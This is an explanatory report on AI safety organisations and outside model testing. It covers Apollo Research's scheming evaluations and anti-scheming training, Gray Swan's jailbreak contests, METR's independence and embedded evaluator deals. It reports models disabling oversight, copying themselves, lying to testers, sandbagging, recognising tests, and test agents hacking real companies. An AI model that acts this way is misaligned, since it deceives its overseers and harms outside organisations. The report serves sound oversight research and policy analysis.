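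A seed investor then pays $4m for 20 per cent of the company and asks the founders to set aside 10 per cent for future staff. Manifund estimates that Apollo Research's seed round was about five times that size.

| Holder | After the accelerator | After the SAFEs convert | After the seed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders | 92% | 89.9% | 63.0% |
| Accelerator | 8% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Specialist fund | 0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
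| Seed investor | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Future staff | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The company has raised $4.35m, and each founder owns 31.5 per cent of it. The seed investor will probably want regular accounts, perhaps a seat on the board, and the right to invest again. The accelerator 500 Global, for example, keeps the right to invest up to $500,000 or 20 per cent of a company's next priced round, according to StartupIntros' *500 Global Flagship Batch 31*.

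Seed investors usually also negotiate a liquidation preference, which entitles them to their money back before the founders receive anything. If the founders sold this company for $4m, investors would receive nearly all of the money. For the seed investor to make ten times its money, the company would have to sell for $200m, even if it never issued another share. A small firm that did valuable safety work for a few customers might suit the founders, but it would disappoint that investor.

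Founders can sell most of a company's shares and keep control if their remaining shares carry extra votes. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven votes each. With the same arrangement, the founders in the example would have about 92 per cent of the votes after the seed round, and would keep a majority until they owned less than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but the founders could still change their minds and abandon it. Luthien's founders have signed pledges to uphold the mission, but the board seat meant for an outside guardian is still empty.

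### Whether the field needs more founders

In his 2025 essay, Kidd argues that too few people start AI safety organisations, partly because the field steers ambitious people away by giving researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than founders. He adds that the sceptical, risk-averse people who worry most about AI are often not the sort to enjoy raising venture capital, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. He declares a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and admits that many of his claims have less support than he would like.

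Kidd concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraint on the field's growth. His main evidence is that applications to MATS from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers deployed was growing only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of about 1.33-fold to 1.78-fold a year. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow only about sixfold in that time. But applications could also outpace deployment if money or good supervision were scarce, or if many of the new applicants were unsuited to the work.

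Several commenters replied that understanding the problem has to come first. One thought the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and developed a good model of AI risk while running them, though he admitted that even this was a weak predictor of success. He agreed that more people should found organisations, but said that anyone who merely wanted the field to grow could join a large existing group and help it hire. Another recommended getting some experience in the field before founding, because founders must make hard judgements without a mentor and may never get clear feedback when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder, and someone else asked whether Apollo had started with one.

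Another objection was that the usual advice to founders, such as joining an incubator and circulating a pitch, leads them to start evaluation companies and interpretability labs much like those that already exist. On this view, a new organisation is worth starting mainly when it addresses a problem everyone else is neglecting, and such an idea may be hard to explain to investors.

Someone who had helped to recruit for the field between 2018 and 2020 also responded with a warning to Kidd's hope that founders will multiply the number of people working on safety. His clearest effect on anyone was to persuade a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety to work on it. A few months later, that person left their job to help make AI more capable at OpenAI.

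Some programmes apply part of the commenters' view in their admissions. BlueDot wants applicants who already know AI safety, and the MATS residency requires at least one team member to have research experience. Entrepreneurs First and 5050 put more weight on general talent and technical skill. The incubators' published totals don't separate founders who had worked in AI safety from those who hadn't, so they can't show which approach produces better organisations.

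## Apollo Research, from fellowship to public benefit corporation

Apollo Research has a fuller public record than most fellowship spinouts. According to MATS, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, did a PhD in machine learning and some independent alignment research before he joined its fellowship, and he credits the programme with bringing Apollo's founders together.

Apollo's first research agenda drew on work at a company as well as on a fellowship. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the organisation, had seven authors, including Lee Sharkey. He had previously worked at the AI company Conjecture, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. There he studied sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and he continued that work at Apollo.

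Apollo began in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities. Apollo Research (2023) told donors that it had some starter funding and could make good use of another $4m to $6m. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

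The founders planned to audit frontier developers' models for deception. Their agenda covered interpretability and behavioural evaluation, which meant breaking deception down into component skills and testing models for each. They argued in *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* that studying a model's internals alongside its behaviour gives stronger assurance than studying behaviour alone. A model may pass an honesty test because it is honest or because it has recognised the test. Its answers would look the same in both cases, but its internal activity might show the difference.

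### What became of the interpretability work

The interpretability team had a difficult first year. It kept its work private for six months because it feared that publication would help others build more capable AI, and the lack of outside feedback hurt its work more than it had expected. It also tried to invent a new framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months, and moved to large models before it understood the small ones. Apollo Research (2024) reported that the technique, the Local Interaction Basis, had given "mostly negative results", though it still thought the theory useful.

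By the end of 2024 the team was trying a new method that breaks down a model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, into small subnetworks that each do a simple job. Most interpretability methods instead break down a model's activity as it processes text. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes encouraging results from the new method, but only in toy models built to test it. A separate project used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to look for deception. Early results suggested that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough to use alone.

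Apollo wanted to go much further. It thought most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier developers' own, and it hoped to become the group outside those companies that improved the methods and looked for flaws in them. It was looking for a large funder to support this.

Apollo's interpretability research moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company where Sharkey is now a principal investigator and his team works on parameter decomposition. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but doesn't mention one for interpretability.

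Apollo's updates don't explain the change, so it is hard to know whether the plan to become a company influenced it. Apollo may simply not have found its large funder. Interpretability was not an obvious thing to cut for commercial reasons, since Hobbhahn later cited interpretability tools as an example of a safety product that could make money.

### How a scheming evaluation works

A scheming evaluation puts a model in a situation where covert misbehaviour would help it reach a goal, then records what it does. Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 had most of the usual parts:

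1. The testers give the model a goal to pursue in a simulated workplace, with files to read and tools to use. In some versions they urge it strongly to put the goal first.
2. As the model works, it comes across information that sets the goal against its developers' wishes. In one test, o1 learned that its developers would monitor it, and would shut it down once it reached its goal. In another, it found notes saying that a new model would replace it.
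3. The simulation includes a way to misbehave, such as access to the monitoring system.
4. The testers repeat the scenario many times and count how often the model takes the opportunity. They then ask it what happened, and count denials separately.
5. They run a control, in which they change one feature of the scenario and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists four kinds of behaviour in the o1 tests: switching off oversight, copying itself elsewhere, manipulating data, and lying in answers to follow-up questions. Mezha's *Нова модель ШІ o1 від OpenAI намагалася завадити себе вимкнути* (2024) reported that o1 tried to disable monitoring in 5 per cent of runs of the shutdown scenario. It tried to overwrite the new model in 2 per cent of runs of the replacement scenario. Without strong urging, it tried to disable oversight in fewer than 1 per cent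 of runs.

The urging accounted for most of the attempts. Tests with urging measure whether the model can scheme at all. Tests without it are better evidence of whether the model tends to scheme, since a model told to pursue a goal above all else is arguably only doing as it was told. Apollo concluded that o1 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm because it wasn't capable enough to carry out such plans.

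Testers also need to tell scheming from error, since a model might delete a file by accident or report a wrong figure because it misread a table. To do this, they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In some cases, o1 denied knowing why something had happened, although its chain of thought referred to avoiding discovery.

To detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, testers can set a model the same questions twice, once with a reason to fail and once without. If the model gets 90 per cent right normally but 60 per cent after reading that a high score will lead to retraining, lack of ability can't explain the difference. Apollo found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

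Apollo designs its tests to support or undermine a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It distinguishes three arguments a developer could make about scheming: that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm if it did, and that the developer's controls would work even against a model that schemes competently. Apollo tested six frontier models in 2024 and found that several could scheme when strongly urged. It concluded that developers could no longer rely on the first argument, and planned to test the other two instead.

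### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI on whether training could remove scheming. The risk is that training teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a person punished for cheating, who may become more careful to avoid getting caught but no more honest.

The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming, because a model can hide a mistake without having any larger plan. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles ban covert actions and strategic deception, even when an instruction calls for them. A model must report violations and treat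 doubtful cases as violations. If it can't comply, it must refuse the task and raise the problem openly.

They then ran 26 evaluations, which together used more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these separately from the training environments, using different methods and for different purposes, so a model could not do well just by remembering its training. OpenAI also ran its own test on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use.

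| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, but deception in the chats fell by only a little more than half. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently. It also says it doesn't fully understand why deception fell less.

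One possible reason is that the models could tell when they were in a test. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed remarks about being evaluated and decreased when they added such remarks. Anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition and would not carry over to real use.

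A hypothetical worst case shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 35 per cent of tests, it will act covertly in 13 per cent of them. If training raises recognition to 98 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.4 per cent, even though the model behaves the same outside tests. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that the effect was this large, but the headline figures alone aren't enough to rule it out.

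The method also depends on models writing out their reasoning honestly and in readable form. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to both models' hidden reasoning, which most outside researchers don't get. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, while OpenAI did most of the training. But Apollo also built training environments, and the two teams shared all their data, so this was a collaboration rather than an independent audit. It would help if a group with no part in the training repeated the tests.

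Ordinary training to make models more capable also increased their awareness of tests, so the problem is likely to get worse whether or not developers train against scheming. Consistent with this, Apollo reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model.

### Why Apollo became a company

From the start, Apollo considered becoming a company. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, the founders wrote that the choice would depend on whether they could get enough philanthropic funding and whether they found a product that increased safety and made money. They suggested auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but were wary of the incentives that would come with selling them. Their Manifund application for about $600,000, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, was more definite and included a plan to become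 a public benefit corporation within a year.

Apollo took more than two and a half years to become a public benefit corporation. Until then it relied mainly on donations, and raising them took up much of its leaders' time. By its first anniversary it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. It had also lost people to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. At the end of 2024 it was still looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums every year. It had just obtained nonprofit status for its own American foundation and expected to leave its fiscal sponsor within months.

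On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Its main reason was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It added that safety research needed to be done on a much larger scale, and that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

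Apollo was already selling work to governments and frontier developers as a nonprofit, so demand is a weaker argument for converting than it looks. But a nonprofit can't sell shares to pay for growth before the revenue arrives. Apollo's fundraising troubles, which the announcement didn't mention, probably made investors' money more attractive.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues more generally for profitable products that make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer, such as tools for monitoring AI agents. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hobbhahn thinks that in some areas of safety, researchers now learn at least as much from customers' reactions as from traditional research.

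His case depends on customers wanting roughly what would reduce extreme risks. If they don't, he writes in *The case for AGI safety products*, safety products are "an actively bad idea", because they pull an organisation towards less useful work. He finds it "very plausible" that customers' needs match this goal in at least some areas. Preventing an AI agent from deleting a customer's database, for example, overlaps with preventing scheming, but a monitor good enough for careless agents might miss one that was trying to avoid detection.

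### The terms of the conversion

The new company had to buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit, as Elicit had bought Ought's. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it and paid the assessed price. This helps with a conflict of interest, since anyone who ran the nonprofit and expected to own shares in the company would have benefited from a low price. But Apollo didn't publish the price, name the firm or say who approved the sale on the nonprofit's behalf, although Ought had disclosed who approved its own sale.

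Fifty Years, the venture capital firm behind the 5050 programme, led the seed round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that investors had offered more than it wanted to take but didn't disclose the total. The best available figure is Manifund's estimate of about $20m. The money was for a new product team, separate from research. Apollo said it would keep expanding its research, and that philanthropy would still fund some of its research and governance work.

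To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved two places on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first to hold one is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024, so he knows the organisation well. Apollo has gone further here than Luthien, whose equivalent seat is still empty.

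The other directors can outvote the mission directors at any board size, unless the mission directors also have a veto, which Apollo didn't mention. The board had three seats at the time of the conversion, and the mission seats are the third and the sixth. Kokotajlo therefore has one vote in three. The mission directors' share would fall to one vote in five if the board grew to five seats, and a sixth seat would bring it back to a third.

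Apollo hadn't settled what would happen to the nonprofit, except that the remaining money should fund work within its mission, such as building up the field of evaluations. It was still working on further governance mechanisms. It also didn't explain who appoints or removes the mission directors, which matters because a director the founders or investors could dismiss would have little independence.

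### Product and research since the conversion

Apollo launched its first product, Watcher, four weeks after the conversion. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to oversee large numbers of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Watcher is meant for security teams and engineers. It has a free version, and larger organisations can arrange an enterprise contract, according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*.

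Apollo's publication list gives a rough measure of whether its research has suffered. The list includes Apollo's assessments for system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2024 to January 2026 | January to early September 2026 |
| Length | About 17 months | About 7½ months |
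| System-card entries | 10 | 6, including one refusal |
| Average time per entry | About 7½ weeks | About 5½ weeks |
| Featured papers | 3 | 1 |

The pace of system-card work seems to have risen slightly, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Two of the six later entries date from 5 February, only 16 days after the announcement, and Apollo had probably done much of the work on them before the announcement. Counting those two as earlier entries would turn the rise into a fall, with an average of one entry about every six weeks before the conversion and every eight weeks after it.

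There is no clear sign that Apollo has become gentler with developers since the conversion. It has since reported that GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo depended heavily on one developer both before and after the conversion. OpenAI's models account for eight of the ten earlier entries and four of the six later ones. Apollo says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, so some of its work presumably never appears in a system card.

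The count of featured papers is even less informative, since Apollo decides what to feature. The one paper featured since the conversion, from July 2026, examines whether models that misbehave less have become better aligned or have just learned what their graders reward. It finds that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward. The work follows directly from the doubts about the 2025 study, and it isn't an obvious project for a company that only wants to sell monitoring software.

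In May 2026 Apollo said that evaluations had become its second priority in scheming research, behind what it calls the science of scheming. It wants to know whether future models will develop unwanted aims by default, and whether training against those aims will fail. It argued that evaluating current models can't answer either question. Four months after taking venture capital, Apollo was planning to do more basic research.

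Apollo's commercial side was growing at the same time. Its monitoring team has a research group and a product group that work closely together, so the separation announced in January doesn't apply to all of Apollo's research. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists the team's summer output, including advice on writing instructions for monitors and a trial attack on Anthropic's system for supervising coding agents. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn under "Monitoring & Product", while Alexander Meinke is head of research.

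Less than eight months of publications is a short record for a research organisation, and Apollo's first interpretability project took about nine months. Closer access to models may also change what Apollo can study. In autumn 2026 it called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a developer with access close to an employee's, and in November it agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

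## Companies that test and attack models for developers

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a long and unusually public example of the deals that outside testers often make with developers. In any such deal, the two sides have to settle who pays, what the tester can look at, which tests it runs, who sees the results and who decides what is published. If the developer controls publication, a tester can do excellent technical work and still tell the public very little.

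Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. It pays a small firm $200,000 and gives it two weeks with a nearly finished version. The firm sets the model 500 tasks and finds that it completes 60 that the previous model couldn't. The developer's staff read the firm's report, fix some of the problems, and put two paragraphs about the test in the model's system card. Readers of the card learn that an outside firm tested the model, but they may never learn that the firm had asked for six weeks or that the model changed again after the test.

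Agreements between developers and testers vary considerably in the access they give. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. A tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot check a developer's claims about its monitoring or staff.

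*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The terms of these contracts are rarely public. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes second-party evaluators, who work under contract to a developer, from third-party researchers. Most companies that sell testing are second parties by this definition, though developers and journalists usually call them third parties.

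### Gray Swan and its public contests

Gray Swan's founders researched attacks on language models at Carnegie Mellon before starting the company. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a program could automatically find ways past a chatbot's safety training. Attacks found on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too, so a developer couldn't protect its model just by keeping its inner workings private. Gray Swan now sells an automated attack service called Shade, which tests a customer's model or agent before release and can run again whenever the customer changes the software.

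Automated search misses some attacks that people think of. To find these, Gray Swan runs the Arena, where, by the company's count, more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals compete to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists several contests from the spring of 2025, including one on models that take images as input and one on models' internal reasoning. Another, on AI agents, involved the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, with its American counterpart as a co-judge.

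The organisers of the agent contest set up 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, with rules the agents were supposed to follow. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break these rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, for instance by getting an agent to open data it had no permission to use. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports the results.

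That is about one success in 30 attempts, which understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-30 chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because skilled entrants reuse what works while others fail repeatedly. Even so, attackers in the contest could get nearly all the agents to break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

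A contest like this measures how well a model resists people who try to make it misbehave. It gives little evidence about whether the model would misbehave on its own, which is closer to what Apollo tests. Entrants also concentrate on whatever the judges reward, so a weakness outside the chosen scenarios can go unnoticed no matter how many people take part.

The contests also supply data for Gray Swan's products. The company has collected more than a million attack records, which it uses to train both Shade and Cygnal, a filter that monitors a customer's AI system and blocks dangerous behaviour. Gray Swan therefore profits from finding weaknesses, whereas the usual worry about paid testers is that they will find too few. But a customer who buys Cygnal because Shade exposed a problem relies on the same company to find the problem and to address it. Gray Swan claims in its funding announcement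 that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than rival products, but gives no figures.

Gray Swan says 11 recent system cards cite it as a security evaluator, which is the strongest evidence of its standing. For comparison, Apollo's publication list has 16 system-card entries over about two years. Gray Swan also says developers have built its benchmarks into their own safety tests, so some cards may cite a benchmark that the developer ran without Gray Swan's involvement. The company advertises itself as trusted by every major frontier lab, but it names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

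Wing Venture Capital and Madrona jointly led Gray Swan's $40 million round in May 2026. Snowflake, which stores and processes data for large companies, also invested through its investment arm and offers Cygnal within its platform. Investors seem to value Gray Swan's work for frontier developers partly as a credential. Jake Flomenberg of Wing said that corporate security teams now want the same standard for every AI system they run. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most of Gray Swan's growth will probably have to come from selling protection to the many ordinary businesses that use them.

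Kolter's two roles, at Gray Swan and as head of the safety committee on OpenAI's board, are an awkward combination. Gray Swan's funding announcement gives his title as chief scientist and leaves out OpenAI, while *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, by the investor Madrona, lists his seat on OpenAI's board among his qualifications. Nothing suggests that he has favoured either side. He could deal with the most obvious conflict by staying out of OpenAI's decisions about hiring Gray Swan, but he would still own part of a company that becomes more valuable each time OpenAI cites it.

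### Atla and models that grade other models

Contests and automated attacks produce far more text than people can read. Reading each of Gray Swan's million attack records for two minutes would take one person nearly 17 working years. Testers therefore often use another model as a grader. They give it the transcript and a description of what counts as a failure, and ask for a verdict or a score.

Atla, which MATS lists among its alumni's start-ups, trained models to grade other models' answers. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small grader that can score an answer on a scale, sort answers into categories or pick the better of two. Atla reported that it did better overall than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 11 benchmarks. A small grader is cheap enough to run on every conversation, and publishing the grader lets other people check its judgements.

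The usual check on a grader is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts, but high agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a grader is right 95 per cent of the time on both good and bad transcripts. It will catch 95 bad transcripts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones. About five in six of its warnings will be false, and people will have to read all 590 flagged transcripts to find the bad ones.

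In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI graders to study how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and too much material to read themselves. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged delegating much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were overconfident.

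MATS still counted Atla as active in autumn 2025. Atla's status since then is unclear, and it has received much less attention than the testers named in system cards.

### METR and its rule on payment

METR is a nonprofit that began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and was already assessing GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It announced plans to leave that September and became a separate organisation in December, according to its *Updates*.

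METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts free access and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. Donors fund nearly everything else. In the six months to August 2026, they committed around $71 million, well over what Gray Swan raised in its Series A, and received no equity in return.

METR refuses payment from developers, so they can't threaten its income, but it still needs permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. METR lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and describes 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered models from the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen, who publish their models for anyone to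 download.

METR has used its position to get fairly strong publishing rights. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their own companies, which ran from February to March 2026. METR wrote each developer a private report and let it approve which of its confidential evidence could appear in the public version, but gave none of them editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but without the statement they would have to guess what had been removed.

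Developers often give confidentiality as a reason to limit access, and METR's experience partly supports this. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later that attackers had systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. Still, an organisation that holds secrets from four competing developers is an attractive target, and few small nonprofits can afford the security of a large technology company.

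### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security start-up in Tel Aviv. It provides the simulated environments in which developers test how well their models can hack. Neither MATS nor Pivotal lists it among its alumni's start-ups, and it seems to have come from the security business rather than a research programme.

A hacking test should take place in a sealed environment where the only targets are dummies. In several tests involving Irregular, models could reach the public internet, and some of them broke into real organisations. Four developers have acknowledged such incidents:

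| Developer | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three incidents in which models compromised real organisations; in one, software uploaded by a model ran on 15 real systems |
| OpenAI | A model compromised a website that had the same name as the test's intended target |
| Meta | A Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company |
| Google | Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 |

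A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also blamed a misconfiguration. Google later confirmed the three hacks and that they had happened during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

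Irregular said in August that the incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a properly sealed environment, and that it had no open issues at the time (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). This fits the developers' explanation that somebody had left a way out. But a misconfiguration only explains how the models could reach real systems, not why they attacked them. In OpenAI's case, the shared name may have made the mistake easier, since the model had instructions to attack a target with that name.

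Irregular later published what it called key findings from its own investigation. The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that security experts complained the post left important questions unanswered. The post added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed and didn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular had also declined to say whether there were any beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google later confirmed incidents of its own, which had taken place in May, well before the post.

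Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality. If so, the affected companies, which had agreed to neither the test nor the contract, depended on those customers to learn what had gone wrong. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) classifies the events as incidents rather than hazards, on the grounds that real harm had occurred.

Four competing developers used the same small supplier, so mistakes in its test environments could affect all of them. Irregular has said it is preparing a paper on how to contain hacking tests safely, according to The Record. An outside account of at least one developer's incidents may come sooner, since METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

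### When the tested company pays

A developer that chooses and pays its tester can replace one that finds too much, without saying so or even intending it. If two firms offer to test a model and one is known for harsh reports and long delays, the other will tend to get the work. There are few frontier developers, so testers have even more reason to keep each customer happy. Most of Apollo's system-card work, for example, has been on OpenAI's models.

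Brundage and colleagues think auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the tester's incentives. Standard terms of engagement would do more, because developers could no longer choose the auditor who asked for the least access. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A waiting period wouldn't help with a case like Kolter's, since he holds both positions at once.

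The most direct remedy is to change who pays, and Brundage and colleagues want people to explore the alternatives urgently. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A tester that annoyed one developer would then be less likely to lose its income. But the Forum's founding members are among the companies that need testing, so much would depend on whether they or somebody independent assigned the work.

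Philanthropy is the other main source of money. The Tech Policy Press proposal describes donations as unpredictable and too small to support a robust system of assessments. METR, which is well known, has raised $71 million this way, but a lesser-known tester might struggle to raise a tenth of that.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation for being too lenient would help to balance an auditor's fear of losing a customer.

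An audit also proves less when the auditor has to take more on trust. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more confidential information and a broader review of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

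The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could benefit if developers had to buy or accept more outside scrutiny. These staff also know better than most people how these deals work. The paper's proposals would restrict testers as well as developers, so it does more than promote the testers' services.

### Evaluators inside the developers

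In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the disclosures about Irregular's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September with a promise of "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, talk to the people who build it, and examine how they decide whether to release it, much of which is impossible for an evaluator who only gets a finished model for two weeks.

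Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would do the work. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer it assesses.

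A month later Anthropic gave METR much closer access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

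OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms at the two developers differ widely:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Time or staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
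| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | — | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against oversight | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |
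| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

What METR can examine depends on its agreement with each developer. At Anthropic, it can look into incidents and the company's practices. OpenAI has limited the first phase of METR's work to a single training run, though METR can set its own priorities within that limit. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

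Apollo has the most detailed terms of the testing companies working with OpenAI. It will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests can't elicit this behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the company's right to publicly explain the limits of its work is essential.

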